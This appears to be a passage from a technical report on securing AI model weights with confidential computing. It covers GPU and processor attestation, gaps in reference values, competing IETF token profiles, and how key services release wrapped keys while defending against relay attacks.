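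The verifier needs protection too. Spina and colleagues place it inside the TEE or beside it, so that raw evidence such as kernel memory layouts and process lists stays local and only a signed result is sent out. This saves bandwidth and hides details that would help an attacker. But a misconfigured verifier could sign false passes that others would trust, so they recommend including a hash of the verifier's policy in the evidence, though someone outside the server still has to know the correct hash.

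### Appraising a server with eight accelerators

Consider a server that runs one confidential VM with eight GPUs. The framework requires a separate report from each GPU, so with the processor's there are nine. The check could run as follows:

1. The verifier sends a random challenge. The VM creates a key pair and derives both kinds of nonce from the challenge and the hash of its public key.
2. The processor signs its report. The VM sends the GPU nonce to all eight GPUs and collects their reports.
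3. The verifier checks the processor's signature, nonce, debug status and firmware version, and compares the VM's measurements with the reference values.
4. For each GPU, the verifier checks the signature, nonce, model, confidential mode, and firmware and driver versions.
5. The verifier confirms that the eight GPU reports come from eight different devices and that the policy expects eight.
6. The verifier combines the nine verdicts and signs the result.

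If the sixth GPU has firmware one release below the minimum, its report fails, and so does the whole server, even though the other eight reports pass. Spina and colleagues allow a warning state for unusual software behaviour at runtime, but hardware checks can only pass or fail. The published data must include the number of GPUs and a verdict for each, so the operator can see which card to update.

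This strictness suits a model spread over several GPUs, because a thief who controls one GPU gets its slice of the weights even if the others are secure. The verifier should also treat "not run" and "absent" in the `measres` claim as failures. Otherwise, an attacker could pass a check by preventing it from running.

The drawback is that harmless faults add up. Suppose that one report in 1,000 fails without any attack, perhaps because a request times out. This rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that the failures are independent:

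- **Eight GPUs and one processor:** the chance that all nine reports pass is 0.999⁹ = 0.991, so false failures block about 0.9 percent of start-ups.
- **A rack with 72 GPUs and 36 processors:** the chance that all 108 pass is 0.999¹⁰⁸ = 0.898, so they block about 10 percent.

In 1,000 start-ups, that would block about 9 servers or 102 racks. The rack's rate would stay below 1 percent only if no more than about one report in 10,700 failed falsely. Checking the rack's NVLink switches too would make the target harder to meet.

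The right response depends on the cause. If the faults are random, the verifier can request another report with a new nonce. One retry would cut the chance of a false failure to one in a million per report and about 0.01 percent per rack. The policy needs to define a retry as part of the same appraisal, because Spina and colleagues recommend fully redeploying a machine once it fails.

If the verifier lacks the reference value for a new firmware release, every GPU with that release will fail the check, however many times it retries. An update across the data centre could therefore block all the servers at once. The operator would then face pressure to relax the check, which would help an attacker with old or altered firmware. It is safer to obtain and test the new values before installing the firmware.

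### Missing and inconsistent reference values

That order works only if the maker supplies the values, and many don't. The blog Unmitigated Risk reports that no public database of known-good measurements has ever existed for Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the chips that record how a computer started. RFC 9683, an IETF document on checking network devices, requires software suppliers to provide signed reference values, but most manufacturers don't. The blog also cites an IDC survey in which 84 percent of IT leaders named attestation validation as their top challenge in adopting confidential computing. These are one practitioner's observations, mostly about start-up measurements on ordinary servers, so they are weaker evidence about GPUs.

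Part of the difficulty comes from how a TPM stores measurements. Its registers hold running hashes, and each new measurement changes the old value:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

Changing one component therefore changes the final value completely. Unmitigated Risk gives the example of a fleet with three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four kernels and three versions of the initial file system, which has 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid combinations for one hardware model, or 360 for five models. The final value also depends on the order in which components load, and some machines load their drivers in a different order from one start to the next.

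Verifiers get around this by reading the event log, which lists each measurement in sequence, and recalculating the running hash from it. If the result matches the signed value, the listed measurements are genuine, and the verifier can judge them one by one. The attestation services of Intel, Google and Microsoft's Azure check properties of the log. But the hash does not cover the log's descriptions of events, so an attacker can alter those. Outsiders also cannot interpret some entries. Unmitigated Risk mentions Intel start-up measurements whose method is under a non-disclosure agreement, and Dell measurements that include undocumented settings.

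The blog describes four ways to work with incomplete values, from the strictest to the weakest:

| Method | What the verifier accepts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Only listed measurements | Breaks with every update |
| Event-log policy | Logs in which each event meets a rule | Needs knowledge of each vendor's format |
| Signed baseline | Any values that a trusted key has signed | Whoever holds the key decides what is good |
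| Identity only | Any genuine device | Shows nothing about the software |

Exact matching is practical when each image produces a single, predictable measurement. A developer that builds its own inference VM may be able to meet this condition, and should try to do so for the software that handles decrypted weights. An identity check alone would accept a genuine machine running any software, so it isn't enough to justify releasing a key.

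Where reference values are missing, organisations usually record them from a machine they believe to be sound. A match then shows only that another machine is the same as the recorded one, so if the recorded machine had a flaw, every copy passes. The list of values also becomes a target for insiders, since anyone who can edit it can approve altered firmware. Spina and colleagues respond by splitting the list in two. The platform's vendor sets the values for the kernel, operating system and monitoring agents, and the customer can add values for its own applications but can't override the vendor's. The verifier has to separate the two parts cryptographically, for example with different signing keys.

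Published values can also cause trouble. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 list has three versions, and the same position can mean different things in each. Position 14 holds a firmware hash in version 1.0.0 and is reserved, with every bit set, in version 1.1.0. In version 1.2.0 it records whether anyone has loaded a debug token since the last reset, and the reference value has every bit clear. A verifier that used the wrong version could compare a firmware hash with a debug flag. Position 1 holds a version number, apparently for the list itself, so the verifier should read that first.

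The same document describes positions 7 and 9 of version 1.0.0 both as the platform firmware's security version. Later versions make position 7 the ordinary version number. A verifier that relied on the older description might apply its minimum security version to the wrong field. Version 1.2.0 also gives position 50 a size of one byte, although it describes a 92-byte structure.

NVIDIA leaves some measurements out of the CoRIM. Position 13 is a hash of a single device's hardware configuration, and position 50 describes a debug token and includes a nonce and the device's identifier, so no single reference value could fit either one on every adapter. The developer has to write a rule for each, because a verifier that rejects every measurement without a reference value would refuse healthy adapters, and one that ignores these measurements would miss changes in them. For example, the developer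 could record position 13 when it installs the adapter and investigate if the value changes.

These problems concern a network adapter, and NVIDIA's GPUs have their own measurements. Before buying GPUs, a developer should ask NVIDIA for the equivalent list, showing which measurements have published reference values, whether NVIDIA signs those values, and how soon it publishes them after a firmware release.

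## Choosing a profile so that evidence can be compared across vendors

A developer that runs its model on several kinds of hardware has to apply one key-release policy to all of them. It can ask every supplier for evidence in the Entity Attestation Token (EAT) format, but EAT defines only a token's general structure and leaves most of the content to the issuer. A profile specifies that content for a particular use. The profiles that matter most for AI servers are still drafts, and each covers only part of the machine.

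### Two valid tokens with nothing in common

Suppose two accelerator makers both issue tokens that follow RFC 9711, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT) standard. Maker A encodes its tokens in CBOR and includes a nonce, the hardware model and the firmware measurements. Maker B encodes its tokens in JSON, signs them with a different algorithm, and includes a timestamp, the device's identifier and its debug status. The tokens have no claims in common. If a key service requires current firmware and disabled debugging, it can check only the firmware for A and only the debug status for B, so it can't release a key to either.

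Two vendors can also use the same claim number for different data. CBOR tokens identify claims by number, and a vendor may use numbers from a private range without registering them. In one draft, claim -65539 contains a hash of the model's weights, but another vendor could use -65539 for a temperature reading. The `eat_profile` claim prevents this by naming the profile that defines the numbers, so a verifier that doesn't support the profile can reject the token instead of misreading it.

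Verifiers' results vary in the same way. The IETF draft for EAT Attestation Results (EAR) allows both CBOR and JSON tokens, and it accepts unregistered extensions. Two verifiers could therefore check the same server and issue valid results that need different software to read.

### What an EAT profile has to fix

RFC 9711 lists the issues that a profile should settle, including encoding, signatures, keys, freshness and required claims. Three IETF drafts show how differently authors can settle them:

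- Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati (2026), in *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment*, define evidence for devices attached to a confidential VM.
- Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, define a verifier's result for an Intel TDX machine with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud.
- Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, defines a signed record of one request to a model.

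| Issue | Poirier and colleagues | Kostal and colleagues | Tsyrulnikov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile identifier | Fixed | Placeholder text in the sample token | Fixed |
| Encoding | CBOR | JSON | CBOR, with only one valid way to write each token |
| Signature | One signature in the COSE format; common algorithms recommended | No algorithm named | One signature in the COSE format; Ed25519 only |
| Finding the signing key | Any method that RFC 9711 lists | No method named | Outside the token, for example in the hardware's attestation document |
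| Freshness | Nonce, or an identifier for a time period | Issue and expiry times; nonce optional | Timestamp; nonce optional |
| Unknown claims | Receiver must tolerate them | No rule | Receiver must reject the token |

If a verifier tolerates claims it doesn't understand, device makers can add information without breaking older software, but the verifier might skip a new claim that reports a security problem. If it rejects unknown claims, it won't miss that warning, but every new claim requires a software update. A key service that protects frontier weights should probably choose a profile that rejects unknown claims, despite the extra maintenance.

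### Two other things called profiles

A supplier that claims to "conform to the profile" may mean a different kind of document.

| Kind | What it narrows | What conformance tells a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| EAT profile | The format and content of a token | That a verifier written for the profile can read the token |
| Common Criteria protection profile | The security requirements for a type of product, such as a smart card | After an evaluation, that a laboratory tested the product against those requirements |
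| NIST framework profile | The outcomes in a NIST framework that matter to one organisation or sector | Which security goals an organisation has chosen |

A GPU with weak isolation can still issue well-formed tokens, and a laboratory can approve a chip even if no other vendor's verifier can read its tokens. A NIST profile applies to an organisation's risk management and does not define a message format. The buyer therefore needs a profile's full title and version to know what it covers.

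### Evidence from devices attached to a confidential VM

A confidential VM can check its own GPU over SPDM. A key service outside the server also needs the results, but each platform might package them differently. Mathieu Poirier and Thomas Fossati of Linaro, which develops software for Arm processors, and Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT propose a common package called the Device Assignment Token.

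The token has a profile identifier, a nonce and one entry per device. The entry's name normally comes from the device's certificate, so a verifier might see `spdm:ACME:WIDGET:0123456789`, which gives the maker, product and serial number. An entry can contain:

- **Measurements.** There can be up to 239, each labelled by type, such as changeable firmware, hardware configuration, device mode or security version number.
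- **Certificates.** There can be up to eight chains, each in a numbered slot.
- **Signatures.** These cover the device's answer to a challenge or its measurements. The entry includes the exchanged messages and both sides' nonces so that an outsider can repeat the check.
- **The device interface report.** This describes the settings of the device's PCI Express interface, including the memory ranges it uses. A VM can obtain it only after the device has locked its configuration.

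Poirier and colleagues require each entry to contain measurements, certificates or both, but they make the signature and interface report optional and leave extra security constraints to the people who deploy the format. One valid token could therefore prove a GPU's identity without describing its firmware, while another could list firmware measurements that the GPU never signed. Before releasing weights, a developer should require measurements, certificates, a signature and an interface report for every GPU.

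The format also covers older PCI Express devices that can't attest. Their entries need only a vendor code and a device code, copied from the device's configuration registers. This lets operators list old network cards beside newer equipment, but the codes don't prove what the device is. A key service should reject any token that lists an accelerator as a legacy device.

The draft does not specify how to convert the token's nonce into the one sent to a device. The token's nonce can be 8 to 64 bytes long, and the example uses 64, but an SPDM request contains a nonce of exactly 32 bytes. Poirier and colleagues describe the VM as broadcasting the verifier's nonce to every device, without a rule for shortening it. One supplier might cut a 64-byte nonce in half and another might hash it, and a verifier that expected one method would reject evidence produced with the other. The derivation rule in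 the framework by Spina and colleagues would solve this, because it uses SHA-256, whose output is always 32 bytes long.

The token also doesn't rule out live relaying, because the signed messages cover the challenge or the measurements but not the key exchange that protects the link. Software in the VM still has to bind the key exchange to those messages.

Poirier and colleagues cover only PCI Express devices off the processor chip. They leave on-chip devices and the CXL and CHI processor connections for later, and they don't define evidence for NVLink. Matching entries to reference values also has to wait for a separate CoRIM profile. Anyone can extend the format to a new connection by publishing the claims, a naming rule and any new registrations.

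The draft's tenth revision dates from June 2026. On 28 August, Smith (2026), in *Call for adoption*, asked the IETF's remote attestation group to decide by 11 September whether to adopt it. The group adopted it, and by 25 September an official working-group draft had replaced the text by Poirier and colleagues. The group will now develop the document, and its claims can still change before it becomes an RFC, so a contract should name the exact revision.

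The IETF has already finished one of the format's building blocks, the Conceptual Message Wrapper, which it published as RFC 9999 in July 2026. The wrapper can carry the format's tokens, and it labels and combines messages from several components.

### Results for Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs on Azure

Greg Kostal and his co-authors from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA wrote a profile for the results that verifiers return. A company might use Microsoft's verifier for one service and Intel's for another, and each returns results in its own format. The profile gives both the same format, so a key service can apply one policy without custom code.

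The result has separate sections for the Intel processor, the VM's software and each GPU. These claims matter most for releasing weights:

| Claim | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `ear_status` | The overall verdict; each section also has its own |
| `ear_all_submods_bound` | Whether the verifier could prove that the components belong together: true, false or unknown |
| `ear_managed_keysets` | A public key from the VM, which the key service can use to encrypt the weights' key |
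| `attester_tcb_status` | Whether the Intel platform's security version is up to date |
| `ear_nvidia_purpose` | The mode in which the GPU attested, such as staging buffers or direct access |
| `matched-env`, `unmatched-env`, `mismatched-env` | GPU measurements that agree with NVIDIA's reference values, have none, or contradict them |

The `ear_all_submods_bound` claim addresses the danger that a genuine report comes from a GPU in another machine. But Kostal and colleagues make the claim optional and don't define what counts as proof. A key service should accept only "true" and reject "unknown" or a missing claim. Its operator should also ask the verifier's operator how the verifier determines the value.

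Under this profile, a key service should release secrets only if every component passes attestation. The profile assumes that the set of components does not change after the check. If an operator adds a GPU to a running machine, the old result no longer applies, so the platform must block the change or repeat the attestation.

The most restrictive assumption Kostal and colleagues make is that each GPU keeps the released secrets to itself and doesn't share confidential data directly with other GPUs over NVLink. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 GB of memory on a B200, which holds about 183 billion parameters at one byte each. A larger model normally needs the sharing that the profile rules out. The profile therefore suits small and medium models better than the frontier models that most need protection.

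The draft's sample token shows how a single verdict can mislead. Its overall status and its processor status are both "affirming", the positive verdict, but the processor section also gives the platform's status as "OutOfDate" and lists two Intel security advisories. The sample may only illustrate the layout, and a verifier's policy could allow old firmware for a while. Even so, a key service that checks only the overall status would send the weights' key to this machine. The service should set its own rule for `attester_tcb_status`.

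The GPU section has similar problems. The GPU passes even though two groups of measurements, covering the chip's fuses and some of its firmware, have no matching reference values. The hardware model decodes to GH100, a Hopper chip, while the measurements that matched belong to GB100, a Blackwell chip. A strict verifier should reject a real token with that conflict.

A program that follows the draft's text may also fail on the draft's sample, because the text calls the result of a certificate revocation check `ocsp_crl_status` and the sample calls it `ocsp_status`. The field is optional, so the program might conclude that the verifier didn't provide it. Kostal and colleagues also renamed many of the VM's claims between revisions, adding an `azurevm_` prefix in May 2026 and replacing it with `tpm_` in July. Software written for the May version wouldn't find those fields in a July token.

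In May, the IETF listed the document as an individual draft outside any publication stream, without the working-group backing that Poirier and his co-authors have since gained. The July revision expires on 20 January 2027 unless its authors renew it. It also depends on EAR, which Fossati and colleagues were still revising in May. For now, a developer can use it as a good checklist for an Azure deployment, but not as a stable interface.

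### Receipts that identify the weights

Neither of these formats has a field for the weights themselves. Borys Tsyrulnikov, of the confidential-computing company Cyntrisec, includes one in the Attested Inference Receipt. His aim is to help regulated industries show what happened when a model answered a particular request. Software inside the TEE issues one signed receipt per request, with 16 required claims. They include:

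- **The model.** A SHA-256 hash of the weights, with a readable name and version.
- **The exchange.** Hashes of the request and the response, and a time.
- **The platform.** Measurements from Amazon's Nitro Enclaves or Intel's TDX, and a hash of the full attestation document.
- **The order.** A number that rises with each receipt, so that a gap reveals a missing one.

Tsyrulnikov also defines three ways to compute the weights' hash, and the choice affects how long it takes. On an Amazon server, he timed SHA-256 at 3.227 microseconds for 4 KB, or about 1.27 GB per second. At that speed:

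- **100 GB of weights:** 100 ÷ 1.27 = 79 seconds
- **2 TB of weights:** 2,000 ÷ 1.27 = 1,575 seconds, or about 26 minutes

The program has to read the data in order if it hashes a single file or several files joined into one stream. With a manifest, which lists a separate hash for each file, it can hash the files in parallel. Using 32 processor cores would cut the 26 minutes to about 49 seconds if the files were the same size and the storage could keep up. A large model should therefore use a manifest. The program can compute the hash once at start-up and reuse it in every receipt.

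An important weakness of the receipt is that Tsyrulnikov doesn't define how its signing key relates to the TEE. He recommends, but does not require, that software create the key inside the TEE and include the public half in the hardware's attestation document. Someone could therefore use a key kept elsewhere to sign a well-formed receipt containing the hash of any weights. The verifier has to obtain the attestation document, check it, and confirm that it contains the public half of the signing key.

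For TDX, the receipt includes the launch measurement and two of the four registers that record later measurements. A verifier needs the full document for the other two. The receipt also has no field for a GPU's measurements. Cyntrisec tested its software on an H100 in Google's cloud in February 2026, but a receipt from that machine would still describe only the CPU side.

Receipts arrive after the weights are in use, so the decision to release the key can't depend on them. They could help a developer confirm that a customer's server runs the approved version of a model. They wouldn't reveal a thief, who would run the stolen copy without issuing receipts.

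Tsyrulnikov published the first version in March 2026, and it was due to expire on 2 September. A second program that checks receipts comes from the same company, so it doesn't show that an independent team can implement the format. He describes the receipt as complementary to another draft, a profile for autonomous AI agents that also identifies models and has its own claims. He suggests a later version could adopt those claims once they are stable.

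### Profiles that suppliers already use

Data-centre operators and chip makers can't wait for these drafts, so they have written narrower rules of their own. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) includes a profile of SPDM for devices such as network cards and storage drives. IBM's Elaine Palmer edited the document, with contributors from Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Intel and others.

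The profile requires some features that SPDM leaves optional. A device must support SPDM version 1.2 or later, provide its certificates, answer challenges and return fresh measurements each time. It must also report in either an EAT in CBOR or the Trusted Computing Group's concise evidence format, so two compliant devices can need different parsers. Signed measurements are only recommended in the list of required capabilities, so a buyer that needs them has to ask for them explicitly.

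The Open Compute Project's requirements and the device-assignment draft are also not fully compatible. The Open Compute Project requires a device that provides no measurement manifest to put its EAT in SPDM's measurement block 240. But the device-assignment draft numbers the measurements in its token from 1 to 239, because SPDM reserves the higher numbers. A VM that follows both documents therefore has no place for such a device's EAT in the list of measurements, although the signed messages could still include it.

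The profile serves the platform's operator more than the owner of the weights. Under this design, the server, its management controller or a trusted service checks each device and decides whether to admit it. A cloud provider normally controls all of these, so a developer that distrusts the provider can't rely on that decision. The developer needs the device's signed evidence so that its own verifier can repeat the check.

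The Open Compute Project lets a device's owner supplement or replace the maker's certificate chain with its own. In a rented data centre, the owner is probably the cloud provider. A key service should therefore accept only signatures that lead back to the maker's root certificate, whichever certificate slot the device uses.

NVIDIA bases attestation for its NVLink 6 switch and several network devices on SPDM and the project's guidelines. But these devices use SPDM 1.1, and the project's 2023 profile requires 1.2, so a device can follow the guidelines without conforming to the profile. The project's text has since moved to GitHub, where it can change more often, so a buyer should also record which revision the supplier used.

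NVIDIA's published reference values for network devices also act as a profile, though NVIDIA doesn't call them one. They define what each numbered measurement means, which SPDM leaves largely to the device maker. A verifier written for the ConnectX-8 list can't apply it to another company's adapter, where measurement 14 may be something else. Customers can already download these values and use them to interpret NVIDIA's evidence, but the values don't make that evidence comparable with other vendors'.

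### What the documents leave open

The table shows whether each of the four documents covers seven things a developer might want to know before releasing weights. "Partly" means a document covers only some of the hardware or evidence, and numbers refer to its sections.

| What the developer wants to know | Poirier and colleagues | Kostal and colleagues | Tsyrulnikov | Open Compute Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
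| Which weights are loaded | Open: device claims only (3.1) | Open: no claim for weights (4.4 to 4.6) | Partly: hash of the weights (5.2.3), but no required link between signing key and TEE (9.6) | Open: measures devices (9.1) |
| Whether a whole rack is sound | Open: devices of one VM (3) | Open: one VM and its GPUs (3) | Open: one workload (1) | Partly: inventory of a platform's devices (8.5.1) |
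| Whether links between accelerators are protected | Open: PCI Express only (1) | Open: assumes GPUs don't share secrets (3) | Open: no such claim (4.5) | Open: checks each device separately (5.1) |
| Whether hardware resists tampering | Open: no such claim (3.1) | Open: no such claim (4.6) | Open: assumes sound hardware (9.7) | Partly: requires a tamper-protected root of trust, without a test level (executive summary) |
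| Where the machine is | Open: serial number only (3.1.6) | Open: platform identifier only (4.4.1) | Open: no such claim (4.5) | Open: device identity only (6) |
| Whether only permitted code can run | Partly: device firmware (3.1.1) | Partly: VM start-up and GPU firmware (4.5, 4.6) | Partly: some processor measurements (5.2.7) | Partly: device code (9.1) |
| Whether evidence works across vendors | Partly: any SPDM device on PCI Express, but no matching rule for reference values (5.2) | Open: Intel, NVIDIA and Azure only (1) | Partly: Nitro and TDX, no GPUs (5.2.7) | Partly: any vendor, but two report formats (8.5.2) |

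No document completely fills any of these gaps. Some are easier to close than others.

A developer can work around the missing claim for weights. On Azure, the VM can put a digest of the weights in the field that Kostal and colleagues reserve for data from the customer's own software. The key service must know in advance where to find the digest and how the VM computed it. The verifier must also check the measurement of the program that produced the digest, because the digest is only as reliable as that program.

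**Permitted code.** In the Azure sample, the verifier checked registers 0 to 7 of the VM's Trusted Platform Module. By convention, these cover firmware and secure start-up, while the operating system uses later registers. A developer would need to require the later registers or another measurement to identify its inference program. None of the four documents has a claim for the kernels that the VM sends to the GPU, so they do not address the SL5 Task Force's concern that approved operations could be combined in a harmful order.

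The gaps for racks and links are hard to close because the documents treat a single VM or server as the unit of attestation, while the largest models now run across a rack. Separate results for each server would not show that the servers and the switches between them belong to the same protected group. Someone could extend the device-assignment format to NVLink or UALink under the rules that Poirier and colleagues set, but only the companies behind those links know them well enough to define the evidence.

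A "tamper-protected" root of trust protects a chip's identity keys, but not necessarily the memory that holds the weights. The Open Compute Project mentions that a device could include its flash chip's serial number in its measurements to detect a swap of that chip. This helps against replaced firmware, but it doesn't detect a probe on the memory that holds the weights.

**Location.** EAT has an optional claim for a device's geographic position, but none of the four documents uses it, and an ordinary server GPU cannot determine its position. A developer can record each machine's serial number and the building where it installed the machine. It would then be able to detect an unknown machine, but not a known one that someone had moved.

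A machine with parts from several companies may need a different verifier for each. In April 2026, the IETF's attestation group discussed a separate draft on arrangements with several verifiers. Arm's Paul Howard supported adopting it and argued for keeping an open mind about how to arrange verifiers, in a thread that also includes a reply from Yuxuan (2026, *Re*). The IETF's mailing-list archive shows that members were still exchanging diagrams of such arrangements in July.

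### Whether narrow profiles do more harm than good

A profile for one vendor's products can defeat the purpose of a common format. Suppose the industry uses two processor designs, three accelerators and three clouds. If every combination had its own profile, as TDX with NVIDIA on Azure now does, a key service might need to support 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 profiles. With one profile per component, it would need 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. Each profile adds code to write, test and update, and a mistake in that code could release a key to the wrong machine.

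Narrow profiles also let a vendor choose what gets evaluated. The Azure profile excludes NVLink sharing by assumption, which is convenient for a first version but leaves out what large models need. If each vendor omits its weak points, a developer can collect a full set of passing results without learning which platform is safest. An attacker would look for the platform with the least demanding profile, since stealing any one copy of the weights is enough.

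People are still proposing new profiles. The IETF's list shows two requests within four days in July 2026 for reviews of another EAT profile. The receipt and the profile for AI agents already overlap, an early sign that several documents may define the same fact in different ways.

The main argument for narrow profiles is that they can name the exact fields a developer needs to check on a particular vendor's hardware. A TDX platform has a separately measured Intel software module, while an AMD platform has firmware in a security processor. A shared "firmware is current" field would hide that difference, so a developer who needed to block one vulnerable TDX module could not check for it. Companies can also finish a narrow profile sooner, because three authors' employers can agree on their own products without waiting for competitors.

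General profiles are hard to make strict, as the device-assignment draft shows. The draft is meant to work for every vendor's PCI Express devices, so it makes signatures and most of the interface report optional. A token can therefore satisfy the profile without containing the information a key service needs.

EAR is a reasonable compromise because it puts vendor-specific details inside a common layout. A monitoring tool can read the common part for all machines, while the key service also checks the details for each type of chip. Kostal and colleagues invite other verifier providers to adopt and extend their profile, which could lead to such an arrangement. But their sample token gives a positive verdict on an out-of-date platform, so a policy for valuable weights must also check the vendor-specific details.

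A developer choosing now should prefer separate profiles for the processor, the devices and the overall result, so it can replace one without rewriting the others. For devices, the draft that the IETF group adopted has the best chance of wide use, but the developer would need to make its optional parts compulsory. For results, the Azure profile is sensible on Azure if the model fits on one GPU. Elsewhere, the developer can use EAR with its own written list of required claims.

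The developer should also ask for the original evidence along with each result. The Azure profile has an optional field for this, `ear_raw_evidence`. With the evidence, a second verifier can repeat the check later, even if it doesn't support the first verifier's profile, and the developer can change verifiers without having every server attest again.

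## Releasing the keys to the weights only to a verified system

Once the verifier has signed its result, the key service decides whether to release the key to the weights. If its rules are wrong, a thief can get the key with a server that passes every hardware check.

### Encrypting the weights and wrapping the key

The developer first generates a random 256-bit data key and encrypts the weights with it. A common choice is AES-256-GCM, which adds an authentication tag for detecting changes to the data. GCM can encrypt at most about 68.7 GB in one message, so a 2 TB model needs at least 30 messages. Smaller pieces are more practical because a server can decrypt many at once and check each one before using it. At 64 MB each, the model has 31,250 pieces, and their 16-byte tags add up to only 500 KB.

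The data key also needs protection, so the developer sends it to a hardware security module (HSM), which wraps it by encrypting it under a second key that never leaves the module. The developer can store the wrapped key beside the encrypted weights, because a thief who copies both still needs the HSM to decrypt them. Changing the second key is also fast, because the developer re-encrypts only the 32-byte data key instead of 2 TB of weights.

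An HSM stops people from copying the wrapping key, but it normally unwraps a data key for any caller with the right credentials. A hacker who controls the key service could therefore request the data key and read it. To reduce this risk, the HSM can unwrap the data key and immediately encrypt it to the requesting VM's public key, so that the key service handles only ciphertext. The hacker could still submit their own public key, so the HSM also has to check that a trusted verifier approved the key. Developers should ask HSM suppliers whether their products can do this.

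RAND's SL4 rule, under which only the TEE may store the weights' key, would remove the outside key service. But a server has to recover the key when it restarts. One method is sealing, in which the hardware encrypts a secret so that only the same program on the same chip can read it. Moe Mahhouk of Flashbots, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, notes in the Confidential Computing Summit's *2025 Poster Gallery* that Intel's SGX has long had sealing but confidential VMs often lack it. Until that changes, a developer using confidential VMs will probably need a key service outside the TEE.

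### Checking that the right weights arrived

Authenticated encryption lets the VM check the weights as it decrypts them, which Spina and colleagues prefer to hashing the whole model at every start. The developer's software calculates a tag for each piece of the weights from the ciphertext and the data key. The VM repeats the calculation, and if the host has changed even one bit, the tags differ and the VM discards the piece. A host without the key can only guess the tag for a changed piece. A 64 MB piece has about 2²² blocks of 16 bytes, so a forgery passes with a probability of at most about 2²² ÷ 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻¹⁰⁶ per attempt.

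Spina and colleagues consider this as good as hashing. That seems right if the attacker lacks the data key, but a valid tag proves only that someone with the key encrypted that piece. A host could put genuine pieces in the wrong order, or replace them with pieces of an older version encrypted under the same key. The developer can prevent both by using a new data key for each version and adding the model's name, the piece's number and the total number of pieces to the data each tag covers.

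An attacker who breaks into one server could make altered weights that pass the check on all the others, because every server that receives the data key can also encrypt with it. A digital signature prevents this because the servers hold only the public half of the signing key. Spina and colleagues call for a signature over a list of the model's files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers.

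Loading a file in some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code contained in the file. A host that could substitute such a file for the real weights might therefore run its own code inside the TEE and steal them. To prevent this, the VM should check the tags and the signature before it opens a file, and avoid formats that can contain code.

The VM can't check the tags until it has the data key, so the key service can't require a successful check before releasing the key. The digest that Spina and colleagues want as evidence can appear only in a later report. If the check fails, the VM should erase the key and refuse to start the model.

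### How a relay attack obtains the key

Suppose a dishonest administrator starts the approved VM on a genuine server, but requests the key from a laptop:

1. The laptop opens an encrypted connection to the key service.
2. The key service sends a nonce.
3. The laptop forwards the nonce to the approved VM, which returns a signed report containing it.
4. The laptop passes the report to the key service, which finds a valid signature, the right measurements and the right nonce.
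5. The key service sends the data key through the encrypted connection, which ends at the laptop.

The attack works because the report describes one machine and the connection leads to another, so the administrator does not need to break encryption or forge evidence. Spina and colleagues call this a relay attack.

To stop a laptop from passing off a VM's attestation report as its own, the VM creates a key pair for the connection and puts a hash of the public key in the report before the hardware signs it. The laptop can forward the report but can't use the VM's private key. If it offers its own public key instead, the hash doesn't match, and it can't edit the hash without invalidating the signature.

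This defence depends on the VM's software. If the approved VM will sign a report containing any value that a caller supplies, the administrator can request one containing the hash of the laptop's public key. The software that requests reports should therefore accept a nonce from outside but always add the VM's own key itself. A developer should check this when reviewing the image.

### MITRE's binding requirements

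MITRE's framework has seven requirements for tying evidence to a connection over TLS, the protocol that secures most internet traffic. Spina and colleagues wrote them for a user who connects to a service inside a TEE. When a VM requests a key, the key service must check the evidence, so it takes the user's role.

| Requirement | What Spina and colleagues ask for | How a key service can apply it |
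|---|---|---|
| TB-1, key commitment | Evidence that contains a commitment to the connection's public key | Refuse any report without it |
| TB-2, freshness | A nonce, a short-lived trusted timestamp or a hardware counter | Send its own nonce, which needs no outside clock |
| TB-3, verification | A comparison of the committed key with the key in use | Do this before unwrapping the data key |
| TB-4, pinning | The same certificate throughout the session | Close the connection if the certificate changes |
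| TB-5, key protection | Disclosure of how the TEE protects the private key | Ask whether the VM's operating system can read it |
| TB-6, binding method | Disclosure of whether evidence travels during or after the TLS handshake | Require an explanation of how the method stops relays |
| TB-7, status | A way to query the current attestation status (optional) | Use it after the release |

TB-1 covers the public key. It also indirectly covers the handshake and the session key that encrypts the traffic, because only the holder of the matching private key can complete the handshake and derive the session key. But a thief who steals the private key from the VM's memory can pose as the VM, which is why TB-5 matters. For stronger binding, the evidence can include a TLS exporter value, which both ends calculate from the connection's secrets.

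TLS also has shortcuts that weaken the link. A client can resume an earlier connection without a full handshake, and the key service might then rely on old evidence. TLS 1.3 allows a client to send data in its first message, which an attacker can record and replay. Spina and colleagues tell operators to disable this early data or reject it. For key release, the simplest approach is to ban resumption and require new evidence every time. A server needs its key only occasionally, so the extra handshake adds little overhead.

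Many load balancers decrypt incoming traffic, inspect it and open a second connection to the destination, so the public key at one end no longer matches the key in the evidence. Spina and colleagues recommend a balancer that forwards traffic without decrypting it. If that isn't possible, the VM and the key service can set up their own encrypted channel inside the TLS connection, with the VM's public key for that channel in the evidence. The balancer then has access only to ciphertext. Spina and colleagues report that such designs are already in production but that no standard covers them.

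An attacker could also copy the encrypted weights, record the key release, and wait for a quantum computer that can break the key exchange. Spina and colleagues recommend ML-KEM, a key-exchange method that NIST standardised to resist such computers, or a combination of ML-KEM and an older method. The threat matters less for a model that will soon be obsolete, but old weights may still help someone cause harm. Any inner channel that carries the data key must also be quantum-resistant, because a quantum-resistant TLS connection doesn't help if a load balancer decrypts the traffic and records it.

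### Attested TLS and its flaws

Attested TLS makes the binding part of the connection setup. In a common design called RA-TLS, the TEE includes its attestation evidence in the certificate it presents during the handshake. The other side can then reject a machine that fails verification before exchanging any data with it. Versions from different suppliers need a shared format to work together, and the IETF and the Confidential Computing Consortium have both worked on one.

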